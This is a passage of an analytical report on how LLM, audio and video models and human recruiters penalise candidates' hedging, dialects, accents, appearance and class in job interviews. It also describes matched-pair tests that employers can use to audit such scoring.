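Even a perfect transcript includes the speaker's hedges. The largest controlled test of how hedges affect scores is the benchmark by Kharchenko and colleagues. They collected 100 interview questions in ten categories from Indeed, Kaggle and Turing, and paired each with a hedged and a confident answer that had the same content. For each simulated interview, they picked ten questions at random. An LLM scored each answer on a five-point scale, then read its own scores and chose to advance the candidate, advance them with reservations, or reject them.

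All seven LLMs scored hedged answers lower than confident ones, with averages of 2.610 and 3.276, a gap of 0.666 points. Hedged answers therefore scored 20% lower (0.666/3.276). Kharchenko and colleagues report that they were rated 25.6% lower, but that figure is the gap as a share of the hedged average (0.666/2.610). The models also more often rejected candidates who hedged or advanced them with reservations.

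The researchers read the models' written reasons from the first 22 interviews with each of six models, half of them hedged. Meta's Llama 70B praised the clarity of eight of the 11 confident candidates and none of the hedged ones. It credited seven confident candidates but only two hedged ones with at least a basic understanding of the technical material, although the technical content was identical. Command R+, the fairest of the models, praised the clarity of all 11 confident candidates and eight of the hedged ones. Llama's reasons suggest that hedging lowered its assessment of technical skill as well as communication, so an employer couldn't remove the penalty just by dropping the communication score.

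The researchers chose hedges that weren't meant to suggest ignorance, but the average combines technical questions, where a hedge can reasonably raise doubt, with questions about teamwork and goals. An employer repeating the test should report separate averages for the two kinds of question.

The models were also smaller than the leading commercial ones of the time, the questions came from software-engineering interviews, and a real product might use a different scale. The result is a good reason to test a product for hedging, but the 20% shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what the product will do. (The team also tried three ways of reducing the penalty, with mixed results.)

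#### How large a gender gap could follow

Olof Arnell's 2020 thesis, cited by Kharchenko and colleagues, found that women in job interviews used only 1.78 more hedges per 1,000 words than men. The experiment, by contrast, compared answers full of hedges with answers that had none.

As a rough calculation, suppose the hedged answers in the experiment had 30 hedges per 1,000 words and each hedge lowered the score by the same amount. Each extra hedge per 1,000 words would then lower the score by 0.666/30 = 0.022 points, so women's extra 1.78 would lower theirs by about 0.04 points on the five-point scale. If the hedged answers had only 15 hedges per 1,000 words, the gap would be 0.08 points.

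If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and half the men pass, a gap of 0.04 lowers women's pass rate by about two percentage points, to 48%. The impact ratio would be 0.96, so an audit would not flag the gap.

The kind of hedge might matter more than the number. Arnell found that women used verbs such as "think" and "believe" as hedges 10.95 times per 1,000 words, against 6.96 for men, while men used slightly more adverbs such as "possibly" and modal verbs such as "might". If a model lowered scores only for the first kind, by the same amount per hedge, the gap would be more than twice as large, at about 0.09 points. If it lowered scores only for the adverbs and modal verbs, men would lose slightly more than women. An employer can check whether a model scores the two kinds differently by testing them in separate pairs of answers.

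A man or a woman who hedges as heavily as the test answers would still lose the full 0.666 points.

### National varieties of English

Rao and colleagues studied real answers. They asked 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland to record a first-round interview for an unspecified professional job, with five questions and up to five minutes for each answer. Technical problems with some recordings left 99 transcripts from India and 95 from the UK and Ireland. The researchers replaced names and places in the transcripts with placeholders such as "Person X", then told GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 to rate each transcript as a recruiter would.

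Both models scored the Indian transcripts lower than the UK ones on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. GPT-4o also scored them lower on self-promotion, but Gemini's self-promotion scores did not differ significantly. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones.

The researchers then used a regression to test whether wording explained the UK group's higher scores. The regression controlled for vocabulary variety, sentence length, reading ease, and the share of words that were hedges or assertive terms like "clearly". The UK group still scored higher on all four measures.

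| Measure (scored 1 to 5) | UK lead after controlling for wording |
|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 0.83 |

This apparent penalty for Indian English may have other causes, because the two groups differed in more than their English. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university. The UK group came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Half of them were 30 or older, about a third weren't students, and all had English as their first language. The regression didn't control for any of these differences.

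Older candidates have usually worked longer, so they have more to say when an interviewer asks about leadership or a difficult colleague. Answers got a higher storytelling score if they set out a situation, what the person did and how it turned out. The UK group's lead was largest on that score, which could reflect more work experience or different storytelling customs, and the data can't separate the two. Comparing the Indian students with only the UK students under 24 would be a fairer test, but the sample would be much smaller.

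The study therefore shows a gap between two groups of people, but it does not show that answers were marked down for their style. An employer that finds a similar gap in its own results should check both the content of the low-scoring answers and the model before blaming either the candidates or the model.

#### What the wording did to the scores

In the regression, scores also fell as sentences got longer and as the text became easier to read. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs give higher scores for sophisticated vocabulary but lower scores for very long sentences, which could disadvantage speakers of formal Indian English.

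The measure of reading ease complicates this, because sentence length is part of it:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Each extra word per sentence lowered the hireability score by 0.014 points, and each extra point of reading ease lowered it by 0.016. Making sentences ten words longer therefore lowers the score by 0.14 points directly, but it also lowers reading ease by about ten points, which raises the score by 0.16. The two effects roughly cancel, as they do for the other three measures, so the remaining effect comes from word length. An extra 0.1 syllables per word lowers reading ease by about 8.5 points and raises the hireability score by about 0.14.

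The models seem to have rewarded longer words, while sentence length made little difference. Rewarding longer words is hard to justify for most jobs. A matched-pair test can check for it by scoring an answer before and after replacing "utilise" with "use" and "approximately" with "about" throughout. This is a safer test than comparing sentence lengths, because the transcription software decides where a spoken sentence ends.

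A more varied vocabulary went with lower scores for self-promotion and storytelling, probably because the researchers measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total. This ratio falls as people speak for longer and repeat common words. The regression didn't control for the length of the answers, so the models may have given longer answers higher scores. If the UK group spoke for longer, that might explain part of its lead too.

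Hedging had no significant effect in these interviews, unlike in the benchmark. There may have been too few transcripts, or too few hedges in them, to detect a small effect. Hedges may also matter less when they are scattered through a whole interview and an LLM reads all of it. A test using candidates' real rate of hedging would help settle this.

#### Changing the names

Rao and colleagues also ran a proper matched-pair test, but it varied only the names. They gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, chosen to suggest a man or a woman, from north or south India, of upper or lower caste. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Region and caste had no significant effect. Gender had a small effect on hireability and positive impression, but it disappeared when the researchers compared the names directly.

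The test changed the names but not the way of speaking, so it couldn't detect a penalty for Indian English and doesn't show that the model treated Indian candidates fairly. Employers often remove names from applications to reduce bias, but these transcripts had no real names and the gap between the two groups remained.

In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in Standard English and Nigerian English. The model rated the Nigerian versions as less professional and described local features as "informalities" or "errors". Four texts are too few to estimate the size of the penalty, and news bulletins call for more formality than interviews. However, because the content was the same in both versions, this is more direct evidence of a style penalty than the comparison of Indian and UK job seekers.

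### Dialect

Unlike accent, dialect includes grammar and vocabulary, which remain in a transcript. In African American English, for example, "she be working late" means she regularly works late. A model that doesn't recognise this usage may treat it as a mistake.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) applied the matched-guise method to LLMs by showing them text in African American English and in Standard American English and measuring which traits and jobs they associated with the writer. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs, and their stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had ever recorded from people about African Americans. Yet the same models were more positive when asked openly about African Americans. Training with human feedback, which companies use to make models less offensive, widened this difference. Sharese King, one of the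 researchers, said in the UChicago News article *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, "we don't have a solution yet".

Those models are now out of date, but newer ones have shown similar problems. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) extended the research to Germany, where more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect. It tested which traits models associated with dialect speakers and what decisions the models made about those speakers.

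In the most recent study, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada wrote 260 groups of sentences, each group expressing one meaning in four varieties: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had ten LLMs with publicly available weights judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable", "capable" and "shady". The models attached different stereotypes to different dialects, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

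Including Nigerian varieties of English helps show whether the models react to race or to a dialect's low prestige. Earlier work compared only Standard American and African American English, so it could not separate the two. Nigerian Standard English is the speech of educated people in a mostly Black country. If models marked it down as much as Nigerian Pidgin, race would be the more likely cause, while a penalty for Pidgin alone would suggest prestige.

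The researchers produced more than half a million scored observations, but these all come from 260 groups of sentences, so the study is smaller than the total implies. Combining those groups with four varieties, ten models and three settings gives 31,200 combinations, each of which seems to have supplied scores for many adjectives. The study also concerns housing, and judgements about a future roommate may not carry over to scoring whether a candidate solved a customer's problem.

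Abdullah calls the bias covert because it affects the probabilities a model gives to words and may not appear in the text it writes. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, he argues that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss it. That is a serious problem for anyone who checks a chatbot by reading its replies, but it matters less for interview scoring, where the output is a number. The bias can harm a candidate only by changing a score or a pass mark decision, and a matched-pair test with enough repeats can detect such changes.

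To build the pairs, an employer should have speakers of the dialect write the versions. LLMs are noticeably worse at producing African American English than standard English, so their versions may be caricatures. The writers should also write the way people talk in interviews, since many speakers use fewer dialect features with a stranger who might hire them.

The employer should then submit the pairs both as text and as recordings, because the two can give different results. Speech recognition software sometimes turns "she be working late" into "she's working late", which removes the dialect before the answer is scored but also loses part of the meaning. At other times it produces nonsense, and the candidate loses marks for something they didn't say.

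## Testing how voice, accent and appearance change interview scores

Some interview software gives the recording itself, instead of a transcript, to a model that accepts sound, or sound and video. An audio model cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and turns each slice into a list of numbers, which it processes alongside its written instructions. Those numbers represent the candidate's words, accent, pitch, pace and pauses, as well as any background noise. A model that accepts video also receives still frames, often about one a second, which show the candidate's face and clothes and the room behind them.

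Some of these cues matter for some jobs. A transcript can't show that an applicant for a telephone job mumbles, for example. But the model receives the relevant and irrelevant cues together, and telling it to ignore accent doesn't remove the accent from the data. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, telling LLMs to ignore who wrote a summary reduced their self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and there is no obvious reason why an instruction about accents would work better.

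Matched-pair tests also work with recordings. A tester can test for accent by using the same script with a different voice, and for appearance by using the same soundtrack with a different picture.

### The same script in different accents

Ahia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of accent in *The Cost of Sounding Different*. They had synthetic voices read the same scripts in five accents, and four models rated the recordings from 1 to 7 for delivery and for content. Because synthetic accents can exaggerate real ones, the team also ran a check with 52 human speakers.

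Although the models transcribed the speech accurately, they described some speakers as hard to understand and lowered those speakers' scores for content as well as delivery.

The lower content scores are the strongest evidence of a style penalty, because all the speakers said the same words. Rao and colleagues' comparison of Indian and British job seekers couldn't establish such a penalty, since their answers also differed in content.

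Because the transcripts were accurate, speech recognition errors also cannot explain this penalty, though they may have affected D.K. at Intuit. Better speech recognition would therefore not remove the penalty. Checking the transcript would not remove it either, because a candidate could lose points for their accent even if every word was transcribed correctly.

Linguists have long separated how strong an accent is from how well people understand the speaker. In 1995 Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing had English-speaking listeners write down what Mandarin speakers said in English, and found that a strong accent didn't necessarily make speech harder to understand. If a model transcribes every word correctly but rates the speaker as hard to understand, its rating seems to reflect the strength of the accent.

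For a telephone job, a vendor could reasonably use a delivery score to predict how well customers, rather than software, will understand the speaker. But the vendor would need evidence from human listeners, who have accent biases of their own. That aim also wouldn't justify a lower score for content.

An employer can't solve the problem by ignoring the delivery score, because part of the penalty is in the content score, where even a modest deduction can matter. For example, if content scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and half of all candidates pass, taking 0.3 points off one group's scores would cut its pass rate from 50% to 38%, and taking off 0.5 would cut it to 31%.

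Ahia and colleagues tested models, not a hiring product with its own scoring guide and pass mark. Their 52 speakers are enough to check whether an effect occurs only with synthetic voices, but too few to measure it precisely. If they were spread evenly over five accents, each would have about ten speakers, and one unusually clear or quiet person could shift that accent's average.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) offers some evidence that synthetic speech is suitable for testing bias. The experimenters gave audio models spoken multiple-choice questions, first in ordinary synthetic voices and then in cloned voices meant to be closer to real speakers, and the patterns of bias closely matched. They also played the questions at 0.75 and 1.25 times normal speed and at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal loudness. Speed made noticeably more difference than loudness. The models were answering questions,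 not judging people, but employers should probably include slow speech in their own tests because people speaking a second language often talk slowly, as do some people with speech impairments.

### Why accent bias can look small

Another experiment found much less accent bias when models assessed job candidates. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, gave 12 audio models recordings of 406 people whose first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean or Russian, all reading the same English paragraph. The models had five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or guessing what a shop customer would spend. In the candidate review task, the model acted as a senior HR manager and wrote a short report on the speaker's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and pay.

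A separate LLM then turned each report into labels, such as "standard market rate" for pay. A person checked 2,280 of the labels across all the tasks and agreed with 97.2% of them.

To measure bias, Lin and colleagues worked out how often each accent group received each label and compared this with the average across the groups. For a group *g* and a label *v*, let P_g(v) be the share of the group that got the label, and let P̄(v) be the average of those shares. With *G* groups, the score is

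100 × [average over groups of ½ Σ_v |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|] / (1 − 1/G)

A score of 0 means that every group received the same mix of labels, and 100 means that no two groups had a label in common. Suppose a model recommends entry-level pay for 30% of the Korean speakers and standard pay for everyone else. The average share recommended for entry-level pay is 5%, so the Korean group is 25 percentage points from the average and the other five groups are each 5 points away. The average distance is (25 + 5 × 5)/6 = 8.3 points, and dividing by 5/6 gives a score of 10.

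Lin and colleagues repeated the accent test on a second set of recordings, in which 24 people read 400 sentences each. They also tested for gender bias with clips of 91 actors. These are the scores averaged over the 12 models:

| Task | Accent, 406 speakers | Accent, 24 speakers | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 12.29 | 8.25 | 14.02 |
| Profile a shopper | 11.72 | 6.28 | 10.56 |
| Write a story | 9.94 | 6.02 | 12.10 |
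| Cast an actor | 8.25 | 4.63 | 6.07 |
| Review a job candidate | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.93 |

Only one model, DeSTA, had a statistically significant accent bias in its candidate reviews when tested with the 406 speakers, with a score of 9.47. Seven of the 12 models had a significant bias when tested with the 24 speakers, who each supplied far more recordings, but their scores were only 1.25 to 5.05.

This may be partly good news, because a request for four specific judgements leaves less room for stereotypes than an open request for hobbies, where DeSTA tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men. But for several reasons, 2.31 is not proof that audio models assess candidates fairly.

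The recordings gave the models almost nothing to assess, because the 406 speakers were reading a paragraph about asking someone to collect groceries. Most models rated competence as medium and pay as average. Lin and colleagues warn that a model can get a low bias score by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Real interview answers would give a model reasons to rate people differently, and accent would have more chance to influence the ratings.

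None of the speakers in either set of accent recordings had English as a first language. The accent bias score compares non-native accents only with one another, so it would be zero even if a model rated all six groups lower than native speakers by the same amount.

The candidate-review score is also an average over the four judgements. In the example above, the Korean speakers' pay gave a score of 10. If the other three judgements had no bias, the overall score would be 2.5, close to the models' average of 2.31. An average this low could therefore hide a large penalty for one accent, although nothing in the results suggests that the penalty in the example occurred.

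To reduce noise, the researchers discarded any label that appeared fewer than ten times in the whole dataset. Each speaker had only one report, so a model could have rated nine people as novices, all with the same accent, without affecting the score. Four of the 12 models scored exactly 0.00 for accent in the candidate review, but that doesn't prove they gave every speaker the same report.

A label such as "solid mid-level contributor" covers a wide range of ability, so a model might judge a speaker slightly less able without changing the label. A seven-point scale is more likely to show the difference. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) had a similar problem when it measured how helpfully speech models answered people with six different accents, because most answers scored 3 on its five-point scale. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring accents ranged from 0.14 points for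 Qwen3-Omni to 0.59 for LFM2-Audio.

Comparing the answers in pairs gave a clearer result. Answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of their comparisons and lost overall to answers to speakers with every other accent. But in 88% of comparisons, the two answers were equally respectful. If a voice chatbot treated job applicants this way, those with the less favoured accent would get worse help in the same polite tone and would have little reason to suspect it.

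The results of *VIBE* and of Ahia and colleagues are therefore compatible. An employer can find out which better describes its own software by running a test that avoids the problems above, using realistic answers, accent groups that include native speakers, and the product's actual scores.

### The same voice with different faces

Video adds the candidate's appearance, which can change how a model rates their speech. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* by pairing the same recordings with pictures of different people. They wrote 240 short workplace remarks in English and matching ones in Korean. A speech generator read each one in a male and a female voice, in Standard American English or standard Seoul Korean.

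The pictures were computer-generated portraits of Korean, white and Black people, all wearing the same grey polo shirt in front of a plain background. Nine models rated each recording without a picture, and then with each portrait of the speaker's gender. Since the sound never changed, any change in the rating came from the picture.

In one test, the models rated how native the speaker sounded, on a scale from heavily accented (1) to native standard (4). The correct answer was always 4. The table shows how the average rating for English changed when the models also saw a portrait.

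| Model | Korean face | White face | Black face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.87 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.21 |
| MiniCPM | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| InteractiveOmni | +0.48 | +0.62 | +0.56 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an accent that wasn't there. If it lowered the rating of each affected recording by one level, nearly nine in ten of the recordings shown with a Korean face were affected. An Asian American who grew up in Ohio could lose marks for spoken English because a webcam showed their face, even when applying for a telephone job.

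The two Gemini Flash models were biased in both directions. White and Black faces raised their ratings, which was possible only because the models had rated some of the native recordings below 4 on sound alone. The gap between Korean and white faces was more than half a level for both models, much larger than the 0.30 drop.

The remaining three models showed no change for any face in either language. Kim and colleagues suggest that smaller models may put every recording in the same category. If so, the lack of change is no better evidence of fairness than the near-constant reports in *VIBE*.

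People make a similar mistake. The linguist Donald Rubin found in 1992 that American students who heard a lecture recorded in the same voice were more likely to perceive an accent if they were shown a photo of an Asian woman rather than a white woman. The models may have learned the association from text and video that people produced, but the experiment doesn't test where it came from.

#### Ratings of expertise and warmth

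In another test, the models rated professional remarks for expertise and trustworthiness, and remarks from service and care work for proficiency and sincerity, all from 0 to 100. The effect of a face depended on the trait. Compared with no picture, a Korean face raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sincerity ratings for English recordings by 3.4 points, while a white face lowered them by 12.7 and a Black face by 3.4. White candidates for a care job would score about 16 points lower on sincerity than Korean candidates who gave identical answers.

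Ratings of expertise differed less, rising by 5.3 points for Korean faces, 4.7 for white faces and 7.4 for Black faces. The model thus marked Korean faces down for fluency but not for expertise, whereas accents in Ahia and colleagues' study lowered content scores too. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues requested the fluency and expertise ratings separately, so a low fluency rating had less chance to affect the expertise rating.

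The matched-pair test should compare scores on each criterion as well as the total, because differences on separate criteria can cancel out. If an employer adds up scores for fluency and sincerity, Korean candidates might have about the same average total as white candidates while scoring much lower on one criterion and higher on the other. If the employer later gave fluency more weight, the average totals would differ, even though its earlier audit had found no gap.

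It is also hard to predict which group will benefit. White and Black faces raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's expertise ratings for Korean recordings, and Kim and colleagues argue that this mirrors the pleasant surprise people in South Korea often feel when foreigners speak fluent Korean. But a Korean face raised the ratings more than a white one (by 6.2 points against 5.9), and the three faces ranked in the same order for English. The model may favour these portraits in this order whatever the language. An employer is better off testing several groups than deciding in advance which are likely to be disadvantaged.

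The experiment used still portraits, synthetic voices and remarks of 20 to 30 seconds, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in a long video interview. An interview gives a model more speech to judge, which could weaken the effect of the face, but it also gives the model far more images of the face.

#### When the face changes the transcript

A face can also affect a system that scores only words, if the transcription software uses video. Some speech recognition systems use video of the speaker's lips to help in noisy rooms. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) used lip-sync software to make videos in which different faces speak the same audio, then compared the transcripts. Changing only the face raised the word error rate by up to 4.05 percentage points.

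In an interview answer of 150 words, that would be about six extra errors. Three were enough to change the meaning of the deaf applicant's answer about the late parcel. A vendor can truthfully say that its scoring model uses only text, even when the candidate's face has influenced that text. Employers should ask whether the transcription step also uses the video.

### How face analysis rose and fell

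Vendors, of which HireVue was the best known, once presented the candidate's face as useful evidence. Drew Harwell reported in the *Washington Post* in 2019 that more than 100 employers used HireVue's system, and that facial movements could make up 29% of a candidate's score, with the rest coming from words and voice.

In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements don't reliably reveal what someone feels. On average, people scowled in only about 30% of the cases in which they were angry, and they also scowl when concentrating, as a candidate might when answering a hard question. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission.

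HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing video images in its assessments. It said that language analysis had improved so much that the images no longer added much value. If so, up to 29% of a person's score had come from information that the company later decided it could do without. A feature can have a large weight in a formula without making its predictions more accurate, especially if it overlaps with other features. An employer should therefore ask the vendor both how much weight a feature has and how much worse the predictions become without it.

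A few weeks later, the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, published a test of software from the Munich start-up Retorio that inferred personality traits, such as conscientiousness, from short videos. The reporters kept the speaker's answer the same and changed her appearance or the scene. Putting on glasses or adding a bookshelf to the background changed the personality scores. Retorio replied that such things also influence people in an ordinary job interview.

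That reply is probably true, but it undermines the case for the software, which vendors promised employers would be more objective than an ordinary interview. A bookshelf is also a proxy for social class. A candidate who shares a bedroom, or who records the interview in a parked car because the house is noisy, can't easily arrange a better background.

The broadcaster's experiment was a small matched-pair test. It showed that irrelevant features could change a score, but not how often they would change a hiring decision, because the output was a personality profile and each employer decided how to use it.

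Voice analysis had similar problems. In 2021 journalists from *MIT Technology Review* tested myInterview, a tool that rates how well candidates match a job. One answered its questions by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article, which the software transcribed as English nonsense. It still rated her a 73% match. A psychologist working with the company said the tool had drawn on her intonation. Tone counts for far too much if a candidate can score well without saying anything relevant.

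The EU's ban on inferring emotions from candidates' faces and voices has since made such products legally risky in Europe. But it doesn't stop a general-purpose model from being influenced by a face while it scores something else, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was when it rated fluency. Face analysis could return in this way without any vendor intending it, for example if a company tries to save a step by replacing a transcript-based scorer with a model that accepts video.

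### Checking what a product analyses

HireVue now automatically transcribes and scores recorded answers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Its chief science officer, Mike Hudy, told Axios that the company's assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related factors. Allison Koenecke, who studied speech recognition errors with Black speakers, said in the same article that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue. She warned that using one speech model for everyone can look fair but produce different outcomes for different people.

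Hudy's statement gives the purpose of the scores but doesn't identify the data behind them. An employer needs the contract to state whether the vendor's scoring model receives text, sound or images, and whether the transcription step uses the same inputs. The employer should also ask what any score for "communication" or "engagement" is based on. Those names could refer to word choice, pace, eye contact or a mixture, and the basis may change when the vendor updates its model.

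If a vendor says it scores only words, the employer can check this with recordings. The employer has two people with different accents record the same scripts and submits the recordings as candidates would. It submits each recording twice to see how much scores vary when the recording is the same. Then it gives the vendor the automatic transcripts of each speaker's recordings to score as text.

For example, the recordings in one accent might average 4.1 and those in the other 3.5, a gap of 0.6. If the transcripts, scored as text, average 4.1 and 3.9, transcription errors account for 0.2 of the gap. If the remaining 0.4 is larger than the variation between identical submissions, it must come from something that isn't in the transcript, and the vendor's claim is wrong.

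A similar test works for appearance. The employer records one answer, keeps the soundtrack and changes the picture, for example by adding glasses or a headscarf, dimming the lighting or replacing the background. Software that ignores images should give every version the same score, apart from normal variation. Lip movements must still match the words, because a mismatch could cause errors in transcription software that uses video and make the product look more biased than it is.

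If the vendor discloses that it analyses sound, the employer has to compare the result with the job's requirements. When hiring a telephone agent, the employer can play the same recordings to the listeners in its phone-audio test. If everyone understands a speaker whom the model marks down, the model has penalised that speaker for something the job doesn't require. When hiring a software engineer, the employer has little reason to give the model the sound.

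## Testing recruiters and comparing them with AI interviewers

To judge a system's style penalty, an employer must also measure the same penalty in the people the system replaces or advises. Suppose a model lowers the pass rate of candidates with a particular accent by 6 percentage points. If the recruiters who used to do the job lowered it by 12, going back to them would double the penalty. If recruiters see the model's scores before deciding, the final penalty could be larger or smaller than either figure.

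### What an accent costs with human listeners

Psychologists usually measure accent bias by having listeners judge similar job candidates who speak in different accents. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 139 results from such experiments, with 4,576 participants. Listeners rated candidates with a standard accent, such as American English in the US, 0.47 standard deviations more hireable than candidates with other accents. With a gap that size, if half of the standard-accented candidates passed an interview, about 32% of equally good candidates with other accents would pass.

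*A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same gap, 0.46. The two reviews probably share many experiments, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

Hiring experience doesn't seem to reduce bias against accents and dialects. Niklas Schulte and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found no evidence that HR professionals were less biased than other people, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024). The disadvantage was no smaller when interviewers spoke a non-standard variety themselves. In *To hire or not to hire*, Kuyucu, Erden and colleagues (2026) also found that 391 Turkish-speaking students assessing candidates for tutoring jobs thought speakers with an American accent were more competent than speakers with a Turkish one,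 even for teaching maths.

Accent bias seems to hurt women more than men. Spence, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), reports that listeners favoured women with standard accents over other women but judged men equally whatever their accent. *Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia* (2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment where 153 listeners rated the employability of Australians from Anglo, Cantonese, Lebanese, Mandarin and Russian backgrounds. Background made no difference to men's ratings, but listeners rated Anglo women the most employable and Russian-speaking women the least. The recordings came from research interviews, so the speakers said different things, which may explain some of the gap.

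An employer should therefore calculate the accent penalty separately for men and women. It shouldn't assume that men face no penalty, because an experiment in Canada with only male speakers found one.

### Whether "hard to understand" is the real reason

Across the experiments, Spence and colleagues found that bias against candidates with accents was larger where listeners thought those candidates had lower social status, which included seeming less intelligent and less competent. Recruiters who reject someone with an accent can say that customers would struggle to understand them, which would be a fair reason for a telephone job if it were true. But the bias was not larger where listeners found the accented candidates harder to follow, as it should have been if difficulty in understanding caused it. Listeners also penalised foreign accents but not regional ones, such as a British accent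 in the US.

The bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, which does fit the recruiters' explanation. But Maindidze and colleagues found no significant effect of a job's speaking requirements.

In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich, 2026), 192 people in Calgary, Canada, listened to four native English speakers and four native Spanish speakers give scripted answers to "What makes you a good candidate for this job?" By contrast with the previous findings, listeners rated the Spanish speakers about 7 points less employable on a 100-point scale. They also rated them about 22 points harder to understand. Each 10-point drop in ease of understanding went with a 4-point drop in employability, which is enough to account for the whole employability gap. Accent strength made no difference once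 the researchers controlled for ease of understanding.

Both results can be right, since Spence and colleagues compared whole experiments and Teló and colleagues compared individual listeners' ratings. But the listeners in Calgary themselves rated how easy speakers were to understand, and someone who looks down on an accent may also report that it is hard to follow. Listeners who believed that accents reveal what people are like, and that speakers could lose their accents by trying, lowered their employability ratings more when a speaker was hard to understand.

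Asking recruiters to write down what a candidate said, as in the phone-audio test, would show whether the complaint is real.

### Class and self-promotion

Recruiters can also infer social class from a candidate's accent. The University of York's *Accent bias in Britain* introduces a project on how accent affects professional hiring. In a study published in 2021, its researchers, led by Erez Levon and Devyani Sharma, had 848 people in England judge mock interviews for a trainee solicitor's job in five English accents. Listeners marked down southern working-class accents in particular. In a smaller test, legal professionals judged candidates by the quality of their answers, not their accents. That is more encouraging than Schulte's finding about HR professionals, though the lawyers may have guessed the purpose of the test.

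Michael Kraus and colleagues (2019) recorded 20 applicants for a laboratory manager's job and played short clips to 274 people in the US with hiring experience. The clips contained nothing about qualifications, but the listeners judged applicants from higher social classes to be more competent and assigned them higher salaries.

Candidates can also reveal their class through what they choose to mention. Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2016) sent invented applications from law students to 316 offices of US law firms. The grades and work experience were the same, but some students listed upper-class interests such as sailing and others lower-class interests such as pick-up soccer. About 16% of the upper-class man's applications got a callback, compared with 1% for the lower-class man, 4% for the upper-class woman and 6% for the lower-class woman. Upper-class signals therefore showed no clear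 benefit for women, though with only about 22 callbacks in all, the difference between the two women could easily be chance.

Self-promotion may also help women less than men. Exley and Kessler's experiment showed that women describe the same performance more modestly than men. But in experiments by Laurie Rudman (1998), people who saw a woman promote herself thought her more competent but liked her less and were less willing to hire her. The exception was men who stood to gain if she performed well. A woman who changes "I helped" to "I led" might therefore be penalized for boasting instead of for modesty.

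To test whether recruiters reward confidence differently in men and women, an employer needs four versions of each answer, a modest and a confident one from a man and the same two from a woman. If the confident wording raises the man's average score from 3.2 to 3.7 but the woman's only from 3.2 to 3.4, recruiters are rewarding the same change in wording by 0.5 points for a man and 0.2 for a woman. A test that compared only the modest versions would find no difference between the sexes.

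### Autistic candidates on video and in transcripts

Autistic people often differ from others in eye contact, tone of voice and gesture, so comparing ratings of videos and transcripts is a good way to test how much these matter. The University of Vermont's *Seeing is Disliking* (2023) summarises an experiment by Whelpley and May in which 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic students gave five-minute speeches as if applying for their dream job. A separate group of 151 students rated the videos and 158 rated the transcripts, without knowing that some speakers were autistic.

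Raters who watched the videos were less likely to hire the autistic speakers, although they considered them equally qualified. Raters who read the transcripts preferred the autistic speakers and considered them better qualified. Both groups judged the same words, so the reversal must come from how the speakers looked and sounded.

Norris, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews*, point out that each speaker answered only one clear question and had time to prepare, which may have suited the autistic speakers. They instead showed employers full mock interviews, either on video or as transcripts. Non-autistic candidates got higher ratings for confidence and communication skills on video than in transcripts, but autistic candidates didn't.

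Some disadvantages remain when employers don't see video. In *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers* (Maras and colleagues, 2020), employers given transcripts of interviews lasting 5 to 30 minutes still rated autistic candidates lower on confidence, communication skills, likeability and how easy they would be to work with. Possible reasons are that a long transcript contains more for employers to react to, and that the autistic candidates had less work experience and so perhaps less practice at interviews.

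### When an AI asks the questions

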